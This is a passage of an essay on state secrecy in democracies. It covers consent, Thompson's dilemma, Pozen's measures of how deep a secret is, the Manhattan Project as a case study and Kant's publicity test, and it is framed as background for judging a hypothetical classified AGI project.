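# Shallow and Deep State Secrecy, Second-Order Publicity, and the Case of a Classified AGI Project

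## Why citizens cannot simply consent to a secret

State secrecy occurs when a government deliberately withholds information from people outside it, and often from other parts of the government too. Every democracy practises it. Cabinets meet in private, police forces run informers, intelligence agencies hide their sources, and most citizens would probably want them to. Secrecy is still a problem for democratic theory, because a democratic government claims the right to act on the grounds that its citizens have authorized it, and citizens cannot authorize an act they have never heard of. Philosophers and lawyers have mostly studied this problem in war, policing and espionage. It would arise again if a government classified some or all of a national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do the full range of human cognitive work.

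### What secrecy takes from citizens

Chinen (2009), in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, argues for openness on the grounds that collective decisions bind people only if they have in some meaningful way consented to them, and that consent is not real where one side used coercion or improperly withheld relevant information. Similarly, a buyer who signs for a house after the seller has covered up the rot in the beams has hardly agreed to buy a rotten house. In a large state, almost nobody consents to collective decisions directly. Voters hand decisions to representatives, who hand many of them on to officials. Chinen thinks this makes information matter more, because the reasons officials give are then most of what connects a citizen to a decision. Once officials stop giving reasons that citizens can follow, delegation gradually becomes authoritarian rule.

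A more practical worry is accountability, since a voter can punish a government only for what she knows it did. Mokrosinska (2022), in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, adds that citizens lose standing as well as control. In her view, citizens of a democracy ought to be co-authors of the policies they live under, and they are no longer the equals of officials who decide in secret.

Secrecy also cuts deliberation short, sometimes on the questions where people disagree most. Mokrosinska's example is the US National Security Agency surveillance program that Edward Snowden revealed. The program rested on judgments about how great the threat was and how much privacy was worth giving up to meet it. Reasonable citizens disagree about both, but the agency's secrecy gave outsiders no chance to debate them.

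The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a harder case because the war was publicly debated. The Bush administration spent months defending it to Congress and the United Nations, relying partly on classified information. Its two main claims were that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction and that Iraq had links to the terrorists who had attacked the United States. Both turned out to be false. In Chinen's account, the episode shows how secrecy can undermine consent even when there is debate, because citizens heard the conclusions but could not check the evidence.

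None of this makes secrecy undemocratic as such. Officials hold back election results until the polls close so that early returns will not sway late voters, and they seal some juvenile records so that young offenders can start adult life without the stigma. *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* (Bruno 2017) goes further, treating secrecy and transparency as complements that can each deepen self-government. Even the argument from consent can support secrecy. American codebreakers had broken Japan's diplomatic code by 1940, and publishing what they read would have led Japan to change the code, leaving the government, and eventually the public, worse informed about the next decision. However, some historians hold that the wish to protect this source also kept important intercepts from the commanders at Pearl Harbor, though others dispute it. Chinen concludes that democratic principles give only rough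 guidance about when to keep a secret, which seems right for general principles.

### Thompson's dilemma

Some policies that citizens would want do not work if officials announce them. The police cannot infiltrate a criminal network after telling it where they will place their agents and how to recognize them. A government cannot usefully warn the markets that it is about to devalue its currency.

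In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political scientist Dennis Thompson argues that democracy needs publicity so that citizens can hold leaders to account for their policies, but that some of those policies need secrecy to succeed. In a passage that Chinen quotes, he writes that citizens cannot evaluate such policies "because the act of evaluating defeats the policy or undermines the process".

Suppose a finance minister plans to devalue the currency on Monday. If the plan were put to a vote on the Friday before, everyone holding the currency would have reason to sell at once, and by Monday the policy that voters approved would no longer be available. If the minister skips the vote, the devaluation may well work, but it will rest on a guess about what voters would have said. A poll on Tuesday would not fix this, because people would be responding after they had seen the result and could no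 longer choose anything else.

Thompson called the problem a "Heisenberg uncertainty principle", after the idea in quantum physics, as popularly understood, that measuring a thing disturbs it. Officials may sincerely believe that the public would approve of a secret, and they may be right, but they cannot find out without revealing what they want to protect. Their claim that the public would have agreed is therefore always a conjecture, and they are the people with the most reason to believe it.

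The two crude solutions are to drop the policy or to drop accountability. Thompson preferred to have citizens debate and approve the rules for keeping secrets, even where they cannot debate each secret. He conceded that this does not cover every case.

Defenders of secrecy have also argued that necessity can justify it without consent. The writer Gabriel Schoenfeld defends the extreme secrecy around the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, on the grounds that a democracy's most basic task is to preserve itself, so the survival of American democracy outweighed the loss of accountability. Mokrosinska replies in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that this argument makes accountability binding only until a threat passes some threshold. Each new threat is a reason to reconsider the threshold, and after enough reconsideration no constraint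 remains. On this view, a secret emergency measure has no authority when it is taken. At most, it can be vindicated later, if the community looks back and finds no reason to regret it.

A legislature could in principle prevent the slide by setting a threshold and refusing to move it. But the officials who judge the emergency are usually the same ones who hold the secret, and outsiders who cannot see the threat cannot tell whether the threshold has moved.

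### The closed meeting

How much citizens can do about a secret depends heavily on whether they know it exists. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished secrets that people know exist from those they don't in *Legal Secrets* (1988), a study of private law. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010) sets out her definitions before revising them for governments. Scheppele defines a secret as information that one party, the keeper, intentionally conceals from another, the target.

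Suppose an employee's boss held a closed-door meeting last week to discuss her performance. If she knows about the meeting but not what anyone said there, its content is a shallow secret. If she does not know that it took place and has no reason to suspect it, its content is a deep secret. When the secret is shallow, she can ask her boss about it, complain, consult a colleague or start looking for another job. When it is deep, it does not occur to her to do any of these things, even if the same words were spoken in the meeting.

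In the same office, concealing what the boss said about an employee is first-order secrecy, the concealment of a particular fact, decision or policy. If the staff handbook states that managers discuss performance in private, lists who may attend, and gives employees a right to see the notes after a year, there is also second-order publicity, which is openness about the decision to keep something secret and the rules for doing so. The employee still does not know what her boss thinks of her, but she can judge whether the arrangement is fair and press for a different one. If the firm hid the handbook, she would not know the rules either.

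Scheppele held that deep secrets are presumptively unjust because their targets cannot guard against them. With a shallow secret, a rational person knows that something is missing and can decide whether finding it out is worth the effort. The target of a perfectly deep secret doesn't suspect that anything is missing, so she makes decisions on information she wrongly takes to be complete. If she had a plausible claim to the missing information, her complaint against the keeper is close to a complaint of fraud. Scheppele therefore wanted the law to forbid deep secrets by default and to require disclosure unless there are compelling reasons against it.

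This presumption should plainly give way in some cases. Pozen's counterexample is the surprise birthday party, a deep secret kept out of kindness. The example is slight, but it shows that depth alone does not prove bad faith. Depth does, however, leave the target relying entirely on the keeper's good will, which is less serious for a guest of honour than for a citizen facing a state.

The idea needs some adjustment when it is applied to a state instead of an office. Scheppele's cases have one keeper and one target, but a government has many officials with different knowledge and loyalties, so a program can be a shallow secret to a legislative committee and a deep one to everyone else. Pozen therefore treats depth as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they learn it. Citizens also have a claim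 to know that the employee's bystanding colleagues would not have, even when a covert action targets a foreign leader, because the government acts in its citizens' name and spends their taxes.

### From Kant to Pozen

The idea of testing government by publicity is much older than these terms. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the general principle on which the agent acts, could not be made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) stresses that the test is hypothetical. It asks whether a principle could withstand publicity, so an official can apply it without publishing anything. Much of the philosophical discussion long stayed with this hypothetical test, though there was occasional dissent. In 1874 the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued that secrecy can sometimes make an act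 right, and that this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret.

Scheppele developed her distinction by studying disputes between private parties, and most of the scholars who adopted it also wrote about private dealings, such as contracts and insider trading. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson applied it to the state in a few pages of *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996). They call a state secret deep when citizens do not know that it exists, and shallow when citizens know there is a secret but not what it is. Scheppele argued that a deep secret damages an individual's power to choose. Gutmann and Thompson use the same reasoning to argue that it damages citizens' power to oversee their government, since citizens who know of a secret can at least challenge its keepers and demand disclosure.

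Thompson then stated the dilemma in a 1999 article. Eleven years later, Pozen published the first extended treatment of depth as a property of government secrets. He argued that many reasons can justify a state in keeping shallow secrets, but few of them also justify keeping deep ones.

### How the United States classifies information

Most of the examples in this literature are American, and the American classification system is based on Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. The White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009) presents the order as a uniform system for classifying, safeguarding and declassifying national security information. Officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage that its release could do to national security. The order still supplied those definitions in August 2026, according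 to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, a post from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the system. Under the order, agencies have their own classification guides, which the Federation of American Scientists described as the system's detailed operating instructions when Obama signed the order. There were more than two thousand guides at the time.

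Agencies reported over 23 million classification activities in fiscal year 2008, a record at the time. Critics have complained for decades that officials classify too much and release too little. Lauren Harper repeats both complaints in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in September 2026.

Members of the public can ask for a review of particular classified information, and an interagency panel makes the final decision on appeal. This procedure suits shallow secrets, because people must know or suspect that a document exists before they can ask for it. It is little help with what officials call unacknowledged or "black" programs, whose existence is classified. Anyone can read the order, but a president issued it, and its publication does not show that the public has approved it.

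### The questions in order

Someone who has to judge a secret program, such as a legislator on an oversight committee, can take the questions in this order:

1. How deep is the secret? Who knows that it exists, and how much do they know?
2. Could officials announce the policy, or the principle behind it, without defeating its purpose?
3. How broadly or narrowly should one describe the policy when asking that? "The police may raid without warning" survives publication, and the date of the raid does not.
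4. Have citizens or their representatives approved the rules under which officials keep the secret?
5. Can citizens read those rules?
6. If the government hides the program's very existence, what could still justify it, and who is in a position to object?

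## Measuring how deep a secret is

A secret can seldom be called simply shallow or deep, because its depth can differ from one outsider to another. Suppose a defence ministry runs a secret program. The finance ministry pays for it but knows only that there is a special fund. The foreign ministry and parliament have heard nothing about it, though one member of parliament has noticed soldiers turning fishing boats away from a stretch of coast in her district. The program is a shallow secret to the finance ministry and a deep one to the foreign ministry, but it is not obvious what to call it in the member's case.

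In Pozen's view, for most state secrets, some officials know the content, other people could find it out if they tried, and a third group could not. Usually some citizens have an inkling of a secret and others have none, so neither fact is enough to classify it as deep or shallow. Pozen therefore uses his four measures to assess how deep a secret is to society as a whole.

The depth of a secret, in this sense, does not depend on how closely it is guarded. The *New York Times* once complained of the "deep secrecy" around the committees in which the two houses of Congress settle the final text of bills. As Pozen points out, the newspaper could complain only because it knew that the committees were meeting behind closed doors. The content of their discussions was therefore a shallow secret.

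### The plot against Prime Minister X

Pozen's running example is an imaginary plot by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to assassinate a foreign leader, Prime Minister X. At the start, nobody outside the agency and a few White House offices has any reason to suspect it. The example is plausible, since in 1975 a Senate committee described several real CIA assassination plots.

One measure of a secret's depth is **how many people know it**. The fewer people who know about the CIA's plot to assassinate Prime Minister X, the deeper the secret is and the more likely it is to stay deep. Each additional person might leak it deliberately or accidentally, and people who know only fragments can compare them. Suppose the president announces that the United States will remove X "by any means necessary" unless he gives up power. This doesn't reveal the plot, but thousands of journalists, scholars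 and curious citizens can start listing the ways a government might remove a prime minister, including assassination. X's intelligence service can do the same, which is why the CIA would prefer that the president say nothing.

But when very few people know about a program, an official who objects to it may have nobody to raise the objection with, and may go to the press instead. Pozen thinks something like this happened with Thomas Tamm, the Justice Department lawyer who telephoned the *New York Times* about the Bush administration's Terrorist Surveillance Program. Pozen suspects that making a very deep secret even deeper can make it more likely to come out. Shallow secrets tend to come out gradually, while deep ones that become public usually do so all at once.

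**What sorts of people know.** Telling another fifty CIA officers about the plot would not change much. They have the same employer and similar training, probably share a view of what is permissible, and are practiced at keeping secrets. Telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers could change a great deal. The lawyers also serve the president and care about national security, but their main job is to enforce the law, and an executive order forbids assassination. They would probably object. If the CIA ignored them, they could take their objection to other officials, who would then know about the plot too. The public still would not know, but someone would be checking whether the plan was legal.

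Unlike the lawyers, members of Congress answer to voters and not to the president, control the money, and belong to rival parties, each with a motive to expose the other's misconduct. But a briefing can be too narrow to make much difference. American law lets a president limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to the "Gang of Eight", the leaders of the House and Senate and of their intelligence committees. Pozen still counts the secret as deep if nearly everyone else in Congress is unaware of the plan and the eight have no real means of challenging it. The secret becomes much shallower if many members understand the gist and the eight can effectively act for them. Bush administration officials often tried to stop the eight from discussing what they had heard with colleagues, or even with staff who had security clearances. A senator under that restriction has no expert to help her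 judge a complicated program.

For this reason Pozen thinks the variety of people who know a secret matters more than their number. He finds a secret less objectionable when it is known to a wide range of officials whom the public has charged with judging such things than when it is known only to a few like-minded colleagues, even if millions of citizens know nothing of it. He admits he has no neat formula for counting types of people. Three lawyers from three agencies might count as three types or one, depending on whom they report to and what they are free to do.

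**How much they know.** A congresswoman who has heard only that "a covert action is under way abroad" can ask questions, but she cannot object to an assassination she hasn't been told about. Once she knows the outline, she can work out which law the action might break and which official to summon. Pozen calls this knowledge "notice," and published rules can provide some of it. Americans expect their government to send undercover agents against foreign terrorists and to classify the agents' names, so those names are shallow secrets even to people who have never thought about them.

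Published rules give much less notice of things that nobody would have guessed. Gutmann and Thompson's example is the radiation experiments that the US government performed on human subjects during the Second World War. The public knew that the country was at war and that wars involve military secrets, but it could hardly have inferred from this that officials were exposing people to radiation. In Pozen's reading, the experiments were a deep secret because they were surprising, even though the same rules on military secrecy covered the choice of which German city to bomb.

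**When they know.** Learning of a plan makes the secret shallower only if people learn of it while officials are still deciding. If the CIA admitted everything the day after X's funeral, the whole country would know about the plot, but Pozen would still call it a deep secret because nobody outside had the chance to influence it. Time alone does not make a secret shallower, but it matters because the number and variety of people who know, and how much they know, can change from month to month. A sensible reason for delay, as with a military landing, may help justify the secrecy but does not change its depth.

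### Deep, shallow and open secrets

Pozen combines these measures into two definitions. A government secret is deep if a small group of similarly placed officials hides its existence from the public and from other officials, and outsiders therefore cannot discover, check or influence what the group does with the information. A secret is shallow if ordinary citizens understand that the government is withholding something relevant from them and can make some estimate of what it is.

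Many secrets fall between shallow and deep. Pozen puts a program there if the executive has told the other branches of government about it but not the public. Illegal programs tend to be deeper secrets than legal ones, because people assume that officials follow the law and so do not think to look for them. Cover stories also add depth. One fairly sharp distinction remains, between secrets the public knows exist and secrets it does not.

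The shallowest secrets are open secrets, which everybody knows a great deal about but the government refuses to confirm. Pozen's example is the labour camps of Stalin's Soviet Union. People knew that certain acts could send them to a camp, although no published code listed those acts. The Communist Party wanted people to know so that they would be afraid, but it did not want to acknowledge the list and expose it to criticism. It also made people complicit in the lie by requiring them to deny what they all knew.

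The camps show that shallowness is worth much less where people cannot act on what they know. A Soviet citizen could estimate the content of the secret quite well but could do nothing about it. In *Secrecy and Separated Powers*, the legal scholar Heidi Kitrosser argues that the US Constitution requires secrets kept by Congress and the president to be both shallow and politically checkable, so that the people's representatives can override them through an open process.

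### Scoring the Manhattan Project

The director of wartime censorship called the atomic bomb the "best-kept single secret of the war", and it was also one of the largest. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) found that the project had 125,310 active employees at its peak in mid-1944. That figure understates how many people were involved, because turnover was high. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, about a fifth of the construction workforce left in an average month. Allowing for turnover, Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the bomb before the war ended, or about one American in 250. The project cost about $2 billion, a little under 1 percent of what the country spent on the war.

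Nearly all of these people knew that they were working on something secret, but few knew what it was. Managers divided the work so that people learned only what their tasks required. The physicist Henry Smyth, who ran two divisions, joked that the rules did not allow him to talk to himself. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*, only project officials and top scientists understood the project's purpose. When Bill Wilcox asked at his job interview what he would be doing at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, he was told that it was secret.

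People living nearby noticed too. The former director of a boys' school at Los Alamos told the Army that everyone in Santa Fe knew there was some sort of scientific project on the site. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* columnist John Raper, just back from a holiday in New Mexico, published an article about a "forbidden city" there. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints it in full. Raper named Los Alamos, put its population at 5,000 to 6,000, identified J. Robert Oppenheimer as its head and repeated stories of huge explosions. His informants' guesses about its purpose included poison gas and a beam that could stop aircraft engines. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, blocked follow-up stories. He also considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, but dropped the idea because Raper was in his sixties.

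Raper's article was one leak among many. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) takes its count of leak investigations from the project's official history. Most of the leaked information was fragmentary, and there is little sign that Germany or Japan drew any conclusions from it.

### What Congress knew

The project's managers intended from early on to keep Congress out. At the end of 1942 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the government's wartime research, told President Roosevelt that a full program to build the bomb would cost $400 million, which was about a fifth of the final cost. He warned that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy", and proposed that Roosevelt ask for money to spend at his own discretion. Bush also worried that any committee would dismiss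 the bomb as science fiction. Wellerstein (2011), in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*, sees here a pattern that recurred later, in which fear of a foreign enemy becomes a reason to hide things from Congress, which is supposed to supervise the executive.

The Army first paid for the atomic bomb with money that Congress had voted for other things. By 1944 this was not enough, and officials had to tell some members of Congress. In *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, a Statecraft interview, the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson says that only seven or eight lawmakers knew that year that Congress was voting $800 million for the bomb. Even eight would have been only about 1.5 percent of the 531 members. One senator was invited to the briefing by telephone an hour beforehand and told not to let his staff know where he was going. The leaders put the money under the heading "expediting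 production", and Edmondson found in the floor debates that nobody had asked about it.

Many other members of Congress knew that something was going on. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson (1945) reported in February that they were hearing about the project from their constituents. The project had 120,000 people on the payroll and trouble finding enough labour, so he thought it was bound to come up in private conversation. There were rumours of waste and expensive housing, and members were growing impatient because they could learn nothing officially. The Army had already refused to let a committee under Senator Harry Truman visit the Hanford site. Appropriations subcommittees had heard about the project in closed session, but only in general terms. Two weeks before writing the memorandum, Patterson had told one subcommittee that the project had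 cost $1.2 billion so far, but had declined to answer several other questions.

The most persistent member was Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the subcommittee for military appropriations. Patterson had talked him out of visiting a project site a year earlier. Now Engel said that he had a duty to find out what the War Department was spending public money on, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson told Engel that he himself did not know the nature of the project. He then recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of the costs of land, roads and housing, which he believed would satisfy him "for the time being". Engel and a few colleagues eventually saw Oak Ridge. Groves later wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether the site needed more money, though Edmondson advises some caution about Groves's recollections.

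As a senator, Truman spent years trying to audit the project. He worked out something of its aim and, according to his biographer David McCullough, let it slip to a constituent. Yet even after he became vice president, nobody gave him a full briefing until Roosevelt died and he became president.

Meanwhile, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, and David Greenglass, a machinist there, were passing information about the bomb to the Soviet Union. Officials did not realize how badly their precautions had failed. Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, describes a page of the project's internal history, written in 1944, according to which prompt action had prevented any substantial loss of information to spies.

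The public learned of the Manhattan Project on August 6, 1945, when Truman announced that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The Smyth Report, a general technical account, followed six days later. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares the project's plant, payroll and workforce to those of the American automobile industry.

The position in February 1945, about six months before the announcement, was roughly this:

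| Group | Knew there was a secret | Knew it was an atomic bomb | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior officials and top scientists | Yes | Yes | Argue inside the project |
| Congressional leaders briefed in 1944 | Yes | Yes | Support or oppose the funding |
| Representative Engel | Yes | Not officially | Threaten an investigation |
| Most other members of Congress | Many did | Not officially | Ask, and meet a refusal |
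| Most project workers | Yes | No | Quit |
| Most of the public | No | No | Nothing |
| Soviet intelligence | Yes | Yes | Help Soviet scientists build their own |

### Can the measures give one verdict?

The Manhattan Project was a much shallower secret than the plot against Prime Minister X if depth is measured by how many people knew that there was a secret. Half a million people knew that the government was hiding something, and some of them complained about it to their representatives. The project was very deep if measured by how much those people knew, since hardly any of them could have named the weapon. It was also deep in its timing, because citizens learned of the bomb early enough to debate who should control atomic energy after the war, but too late to have any say in building it or using it on Hiroshima.

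Variety is the hardest measure to score. The project employed a mix of physicists, plumbers, clerks and soldiers, but Pozen is interested in people who can demand disclosure or challenge a decision, and a plumber at Oak Ridge could do neither. The briefed congressional leaders belonged to a separate branch of government and could have objected, but officials had briefed them to secure funding and keep their colleagues from asking questions. On Pozen's test for the Gang of Eight, this is closer to a deep secret than a shallow one.

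Averaging scores for the four measures can make a secret look shallower without giving citizens any more control, because a large number of uninformed people cannot replace a few informed ones with the power to object. If each measure is scored from 0 for shallow to 10 for deep, the project might get 2 for numbers, 7 for variety, 8 for how much people knew and 9 for timing, which averages 6.5. If the Army had then hired another half a million labourers and told them nothing, the score for numbers might have dropped to 0 and the average to 6, but no citizen would have gained any more control over the bomb. Different weights would change the figures without fixing this problem.

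The measures make more sense as evidence of whether outsiders can find out about a policy and affect it, which is the basis of Pozen's definitions. The size of the workforce did make the spending a shallower secret, because workers talked, constituents wrote to their representatives, Engel made threats, and the War Department considered giving him some figures. But the purpose of the spending stayed as deep a secret as before, and nobody in that chain could ask whether the country should build an atomic bomb. What the spies knew should not count towards shallowness, since it gave American citizens no control over anything. It does weaken the case for the secrecy, because Soviet intelligence had information that the government was refusing to give members of Congress.

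Some evidence suggests the secret was shallower. History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* reports Wellerstein's view that an atomic super-weapon was something of an "open secret" in Washington before its use. If so, more members of Congress may have had an idea of the truth than the official refusals suggest. But a congressman who had heard about the bomb over dinner could not easily use that gossip in a debate, because officials would confirm nothing and his own leaders wanted silence. For most people outside Washington, the bomb was not an open secret.

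The bomb is probably best described as a deep secret to the public until Hiroshima, and as a secret from Congress that was deep in 1943 and had become partly shallow by early 1945. The secret here is that the Army was developing an atomic weapon in particular, since everyone assumed it was developing weapons of some kind. This description is clumsier than a number, but a legislator can learn from it who didn't know, what they didn't know, and until when.

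Nobody has tested whether secrets that score as deeper on these measures lead to worse policy, and Pozen doubts that anyone easily could. A researcher would have to measure both depth and the quality of decisions, then estimate what officials would have done with more people watching. She would also be limited to deep secrets that have come out, and couldn't know how they compare with those still hidden.

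## Applying Kant's publicity test

Kant offered his publicity test as a way to detect whether a secret wrongs anyone, which we cannot learn from how deep the secret is. In the second appendix to *Perpetual Peace*, he calls "all actions relating to the right of other men" unjust "if their maxim is not consistent with publicity".

Part of Kant's reasoning is that justice can only be something publicly known, so a claim of right that nobody could state openly is not a claim of right. He also considered plans that depend on secrecy. Suppose a minister cannot reveal her maxim without ruining her plan and turning everyone against her. Kant thought that such universal and predictable opposition could only arise because the maxim threatens everyone with injustice.

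### Running the test

An official can run the test in three steps:

1. State the maxim, including its purpose.
2. Imagine announcing it, before acting, to the people whose rights it affects.
3. Ask whether the plan could still achieve its purpose. If the announcement would defeat it, the maxim is self-frustrating and acting on it is unjust.

One of Kant's examples is a ruler who has promised to help another state and now thinks that keeping the promise would endanger his own. He reasons that he answers to nobody as sovereign but must answer to the state as its highest official, and that in this second role he may break a promise he made as sovereign. If he announced this as his general practice, other states would avoid making alliances with him, and he would soon be unable to continue it. Kant concludes that the maxim is illegitimate.

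The test applies to maxims, not to single acts. A detective who taps a suspect's telephone cannot announce the tap, but she can announce the principle that the police may tap suspects' telephones with a judge's permission, which is enough for Kant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her actual motives do not have to withstand publicity either. *Kant's principle of publicity, global governance, and international negotiations* (Novak, 2025) quotes the philosopher David Luban's everyday version of the test, in which an agent asks whether he could still get away with an action if people knew both what he was doing and why. Taken literally, this version is stricter than Kant's, because the detective could not get away with her tap if the suspect knew about it.

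The test is also hypothetical, an "experiment of pure reason" in Kant's words. Novak cites the political theorist Simone Chambers, who pointed out that it is odd that someone can run a test of publicity in private, and even alone. For governments, this raises Thompson's problem again, since an official may imagine a public that agrees with her.

Finally, a policy can pass the test and still be unjust. Kant acknowledged this, since someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide his plans. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, passing the publicity test rules out only one way a maxim can be wrong, whereas a maxim is permissible if it satisfies the categorical imperative, Kant's general rule that people should act only on maxims they could will as universal law.

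### Rebels and small states

Kant's most controversial example is rebellion against a tyrant. He agrees that a tyrant who loses his throne suffers no injustice, but he still thinks the rebels act wrongly. To publish their maxim, the people would have to declare, when they founded the state, that they might sometimes use force against its ruler. They would then be claiming lawful power over him, so he would not really be the ruler, and Kant thinks that without a ruler there could be no state. The announcement would therefore prevent the people from founding the state they wanted. The ruler, by contrast, can announce that he will execute the ringleaders of any revolt, because nobody is strong enough to stop him.

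This argument depends on two assumptions, that a ruler must have absolute power and that no state can exist without such a ruler. Few people would now accept either. Germany is a state even though its constitution gives citizens a right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available.

In another of Kant's examples, a small state divides the territory of a larger one, which needs continuous territory to survive. Kant argues that the larger state could not let a maxim of taking over the smaller one become known. Small states would unite against it early, or other great powers would compete for the same territory, and the plan would become impracticable. He adds that the injustice may be very great even though the victim is small.

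Kant treats preventive war the same way. If weaker states announced that they would join together to attack any neighbour that grew too powerful, the neighbour would attack them first. The plot against Prime Minister X would also fail the publicity test, as deep secrets tend to.

These examples differ from the case of rebellion, where a published right to rebel is supposed to contradict the very idea of a state, however anyone responds. A published plan to annex a neighbour involves no such contradiction and fails only because other people hear of it in time to stop it. Whether they can depends on how strong they are.

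### The affirmative formula

Kant ends the appendix with another formula. He holds that any maxim that would fail without publicity is consistent with both right and politics. He reasons that a policy that can succeed only in the open must suit the public's general aim, which he takes to be happiness, and must give people no cause for distrust. A voluntary vaccination campaign might be an example, since it fails unless people hear about it and trust those running it. Kant put off a fuller explanation and never gave one.

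Some readers think the affirmative formula matters more than the negative one. A blog post on Kant, *affirmative principle of publicity* (2009), argues that the negative formula can never ensure justice and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy was wrong to concentrate on it. Others doubt that the two formulas fit together. Novak reports the philosopher Domingo García-Marzá's point that the affirmative formula seems to depend on the public's actual approval, which an official cannot discover by reasoning alone.

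The formula also seems to justify too much. A tyrant's threat to execute rebels deters nobody unless people hear of it, so the threat needs publicity to achieve its end. A defender could reply that Kant had in mind policies that need the public's trust, whereas a threat needs only the public's fear. That is probably what he meant, but then whether a policy passes depends mostly on its need for trust. The affirmative formula is also little help in judging a secret program. Such a program does not normally need publicity to succeed, so the formula cannot show that it is just, and Kant never suggested that a policy is unjust merely because it could succeed without publicity.

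### Knowing, knowing together and debating

Kant did not say exactly what it takes for a maxim to be public. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luban distinguishes several possibilities. Publicity could mean general knowledge, where each person knows the maxim or can find it out; mutual knowledge, where each person also knows that the others know; or critical debate, where people discuss what they know.

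The result can depend on whether people only know of a plan or also know that others know of it. For example, every small state on a great power's border might privately learn that the power plans to absorb them all, but believe that it alone has been warned. None would propose an alliance, because each would expect the others to think it was exaggerating. The plan could then succeed even though every state knew of it. If the states learned that they all knew, they could unite, and the plan would fail. The forced denials about Stalin's labour camps isolated people in a similar way, by making it dangerous to find out who else objected.

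Debate can mean two things. If a maxim only has to be a fit subject for discussion, almost every maxim passes, since people can discuss even a proposal to invade a neighbour. If the maxim has to win the debate, the result depends on who takes part, and a prejudiced audience may approve an unjust policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that either version fits Kant's text. Mutual knowledge seems the most useful reading for his examples from international politics, because the plans in them fail when their opponents act together.

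### Who counts as the public

Kant used the word "public" in more than one sense. In *What is Enlightenment?* (1784), he meant the readers a scholar addresses in print. For the publicity test, Novak follows the scholar Kevin Davis, who takes the public to be an ideal one of rational, disinterested people who consider the general interest. The advantage is that a plan doesn't pass the test merely because actual people approve of it. A real town might cheer its council's plan to drive out an unpopular minority, and nobody would want to call the plan acceptable for that reason.

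But an ideal public does not fit Kant's examples. The great powers that compete for the small state and the ruler who executes rebels are self-interested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the idea of a self-frustrating maxim no longer applies once the public is ideal.

Kant therefore seems to have used one name for two tests. A maxim fails the first if impartial judges would reject it, and fails the second if interested people would foil it. A maxim can pass either test and fail the other. Impartial judges would reject the invasion of a small country that has no allies, though nobody may be able to foil it. They would approve of arresting a gang that would escape if it heard the police were coming.

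It is also unclear whether "the public" means a government's own citizens or everyone the policy affects. Kant's formula covers the rights of "other men", and most of his examples are about wrongs to foreign states, so he can hardly have meant only citizens. Democratic theorists usually focus more on citizens. In 1940, American voters might well have approved of reading Japan's diplomatic messages, but the Japanese government certainly would not have.

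For impartial judges, this is a question about whose interests to weigh. If the test is whether an announcement would defeat the policy, it hardly matters whom officials mean to address, because foreign governments would hear it too. Japan would have changed its code after an announcement whether or not American voters approved of the policy. Failing that version of the test is therefore little evidence of whether citizens would object to a policy.

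### Tyrants pass and police raids fail

A ruler whom nobody can resist can announce any plan and still carry it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the uncomfortable conclusion that the stronger a despot is, the more of his maxims may pass the publicity test. Its example is a large state that plans to take over a small one when other countries are unlikely to intervene, as with Cuba or Chechnya. Publicity would not stop that plan from working, so Kant's argument against annexation no longer applies.

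Kant's partial answer to this is that a policy can pass the test and still be unjust, as a tyrant's might. However, this does not explain why the verdict should change with the balance of power. If a middling state plans to annex its neighbour, the maxim fails the test and the plan is unjust. If the state doubles its army, the same maxim passes, although the neighbour would lose just as much.

The test also disadvantages the weak, who have more need of secrecy. A family hiding refugees from a murderous regime cannot announce what it is doing, while the regime can announce that it is hunting the refugees. On a literal reading of Kant's formula, the family acts unjustly and the regime may pass the test.

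For a more ordinary example, suppose the police plan a raid on a particular day to arrest the members of a local mafia. If they announced the date, every mafioso would hide that day and the raid would achieve nothing. A maxim that includes the date is therefore self-frustrating, but it is hard to believe that the raid is unjust. One could leave the date out of the maxim, but this raises the problem of how broadly officials may describe what they do.

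The family and police examples both show a gap in Kant's argument. He infers that a plan is unjust from the fact that announcing it would defeat it, but he offers little to support that inference. He says that the principle, like an axiom, is certain without proof. His remark about universal opposition may supply part of the connection, since a plan that everyone would resist probably does threaten everyone. But most of the town would welcome a police raid on the mafia, and the mafia could still defeat the raid alone if the police announced it.

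### Luban's repair

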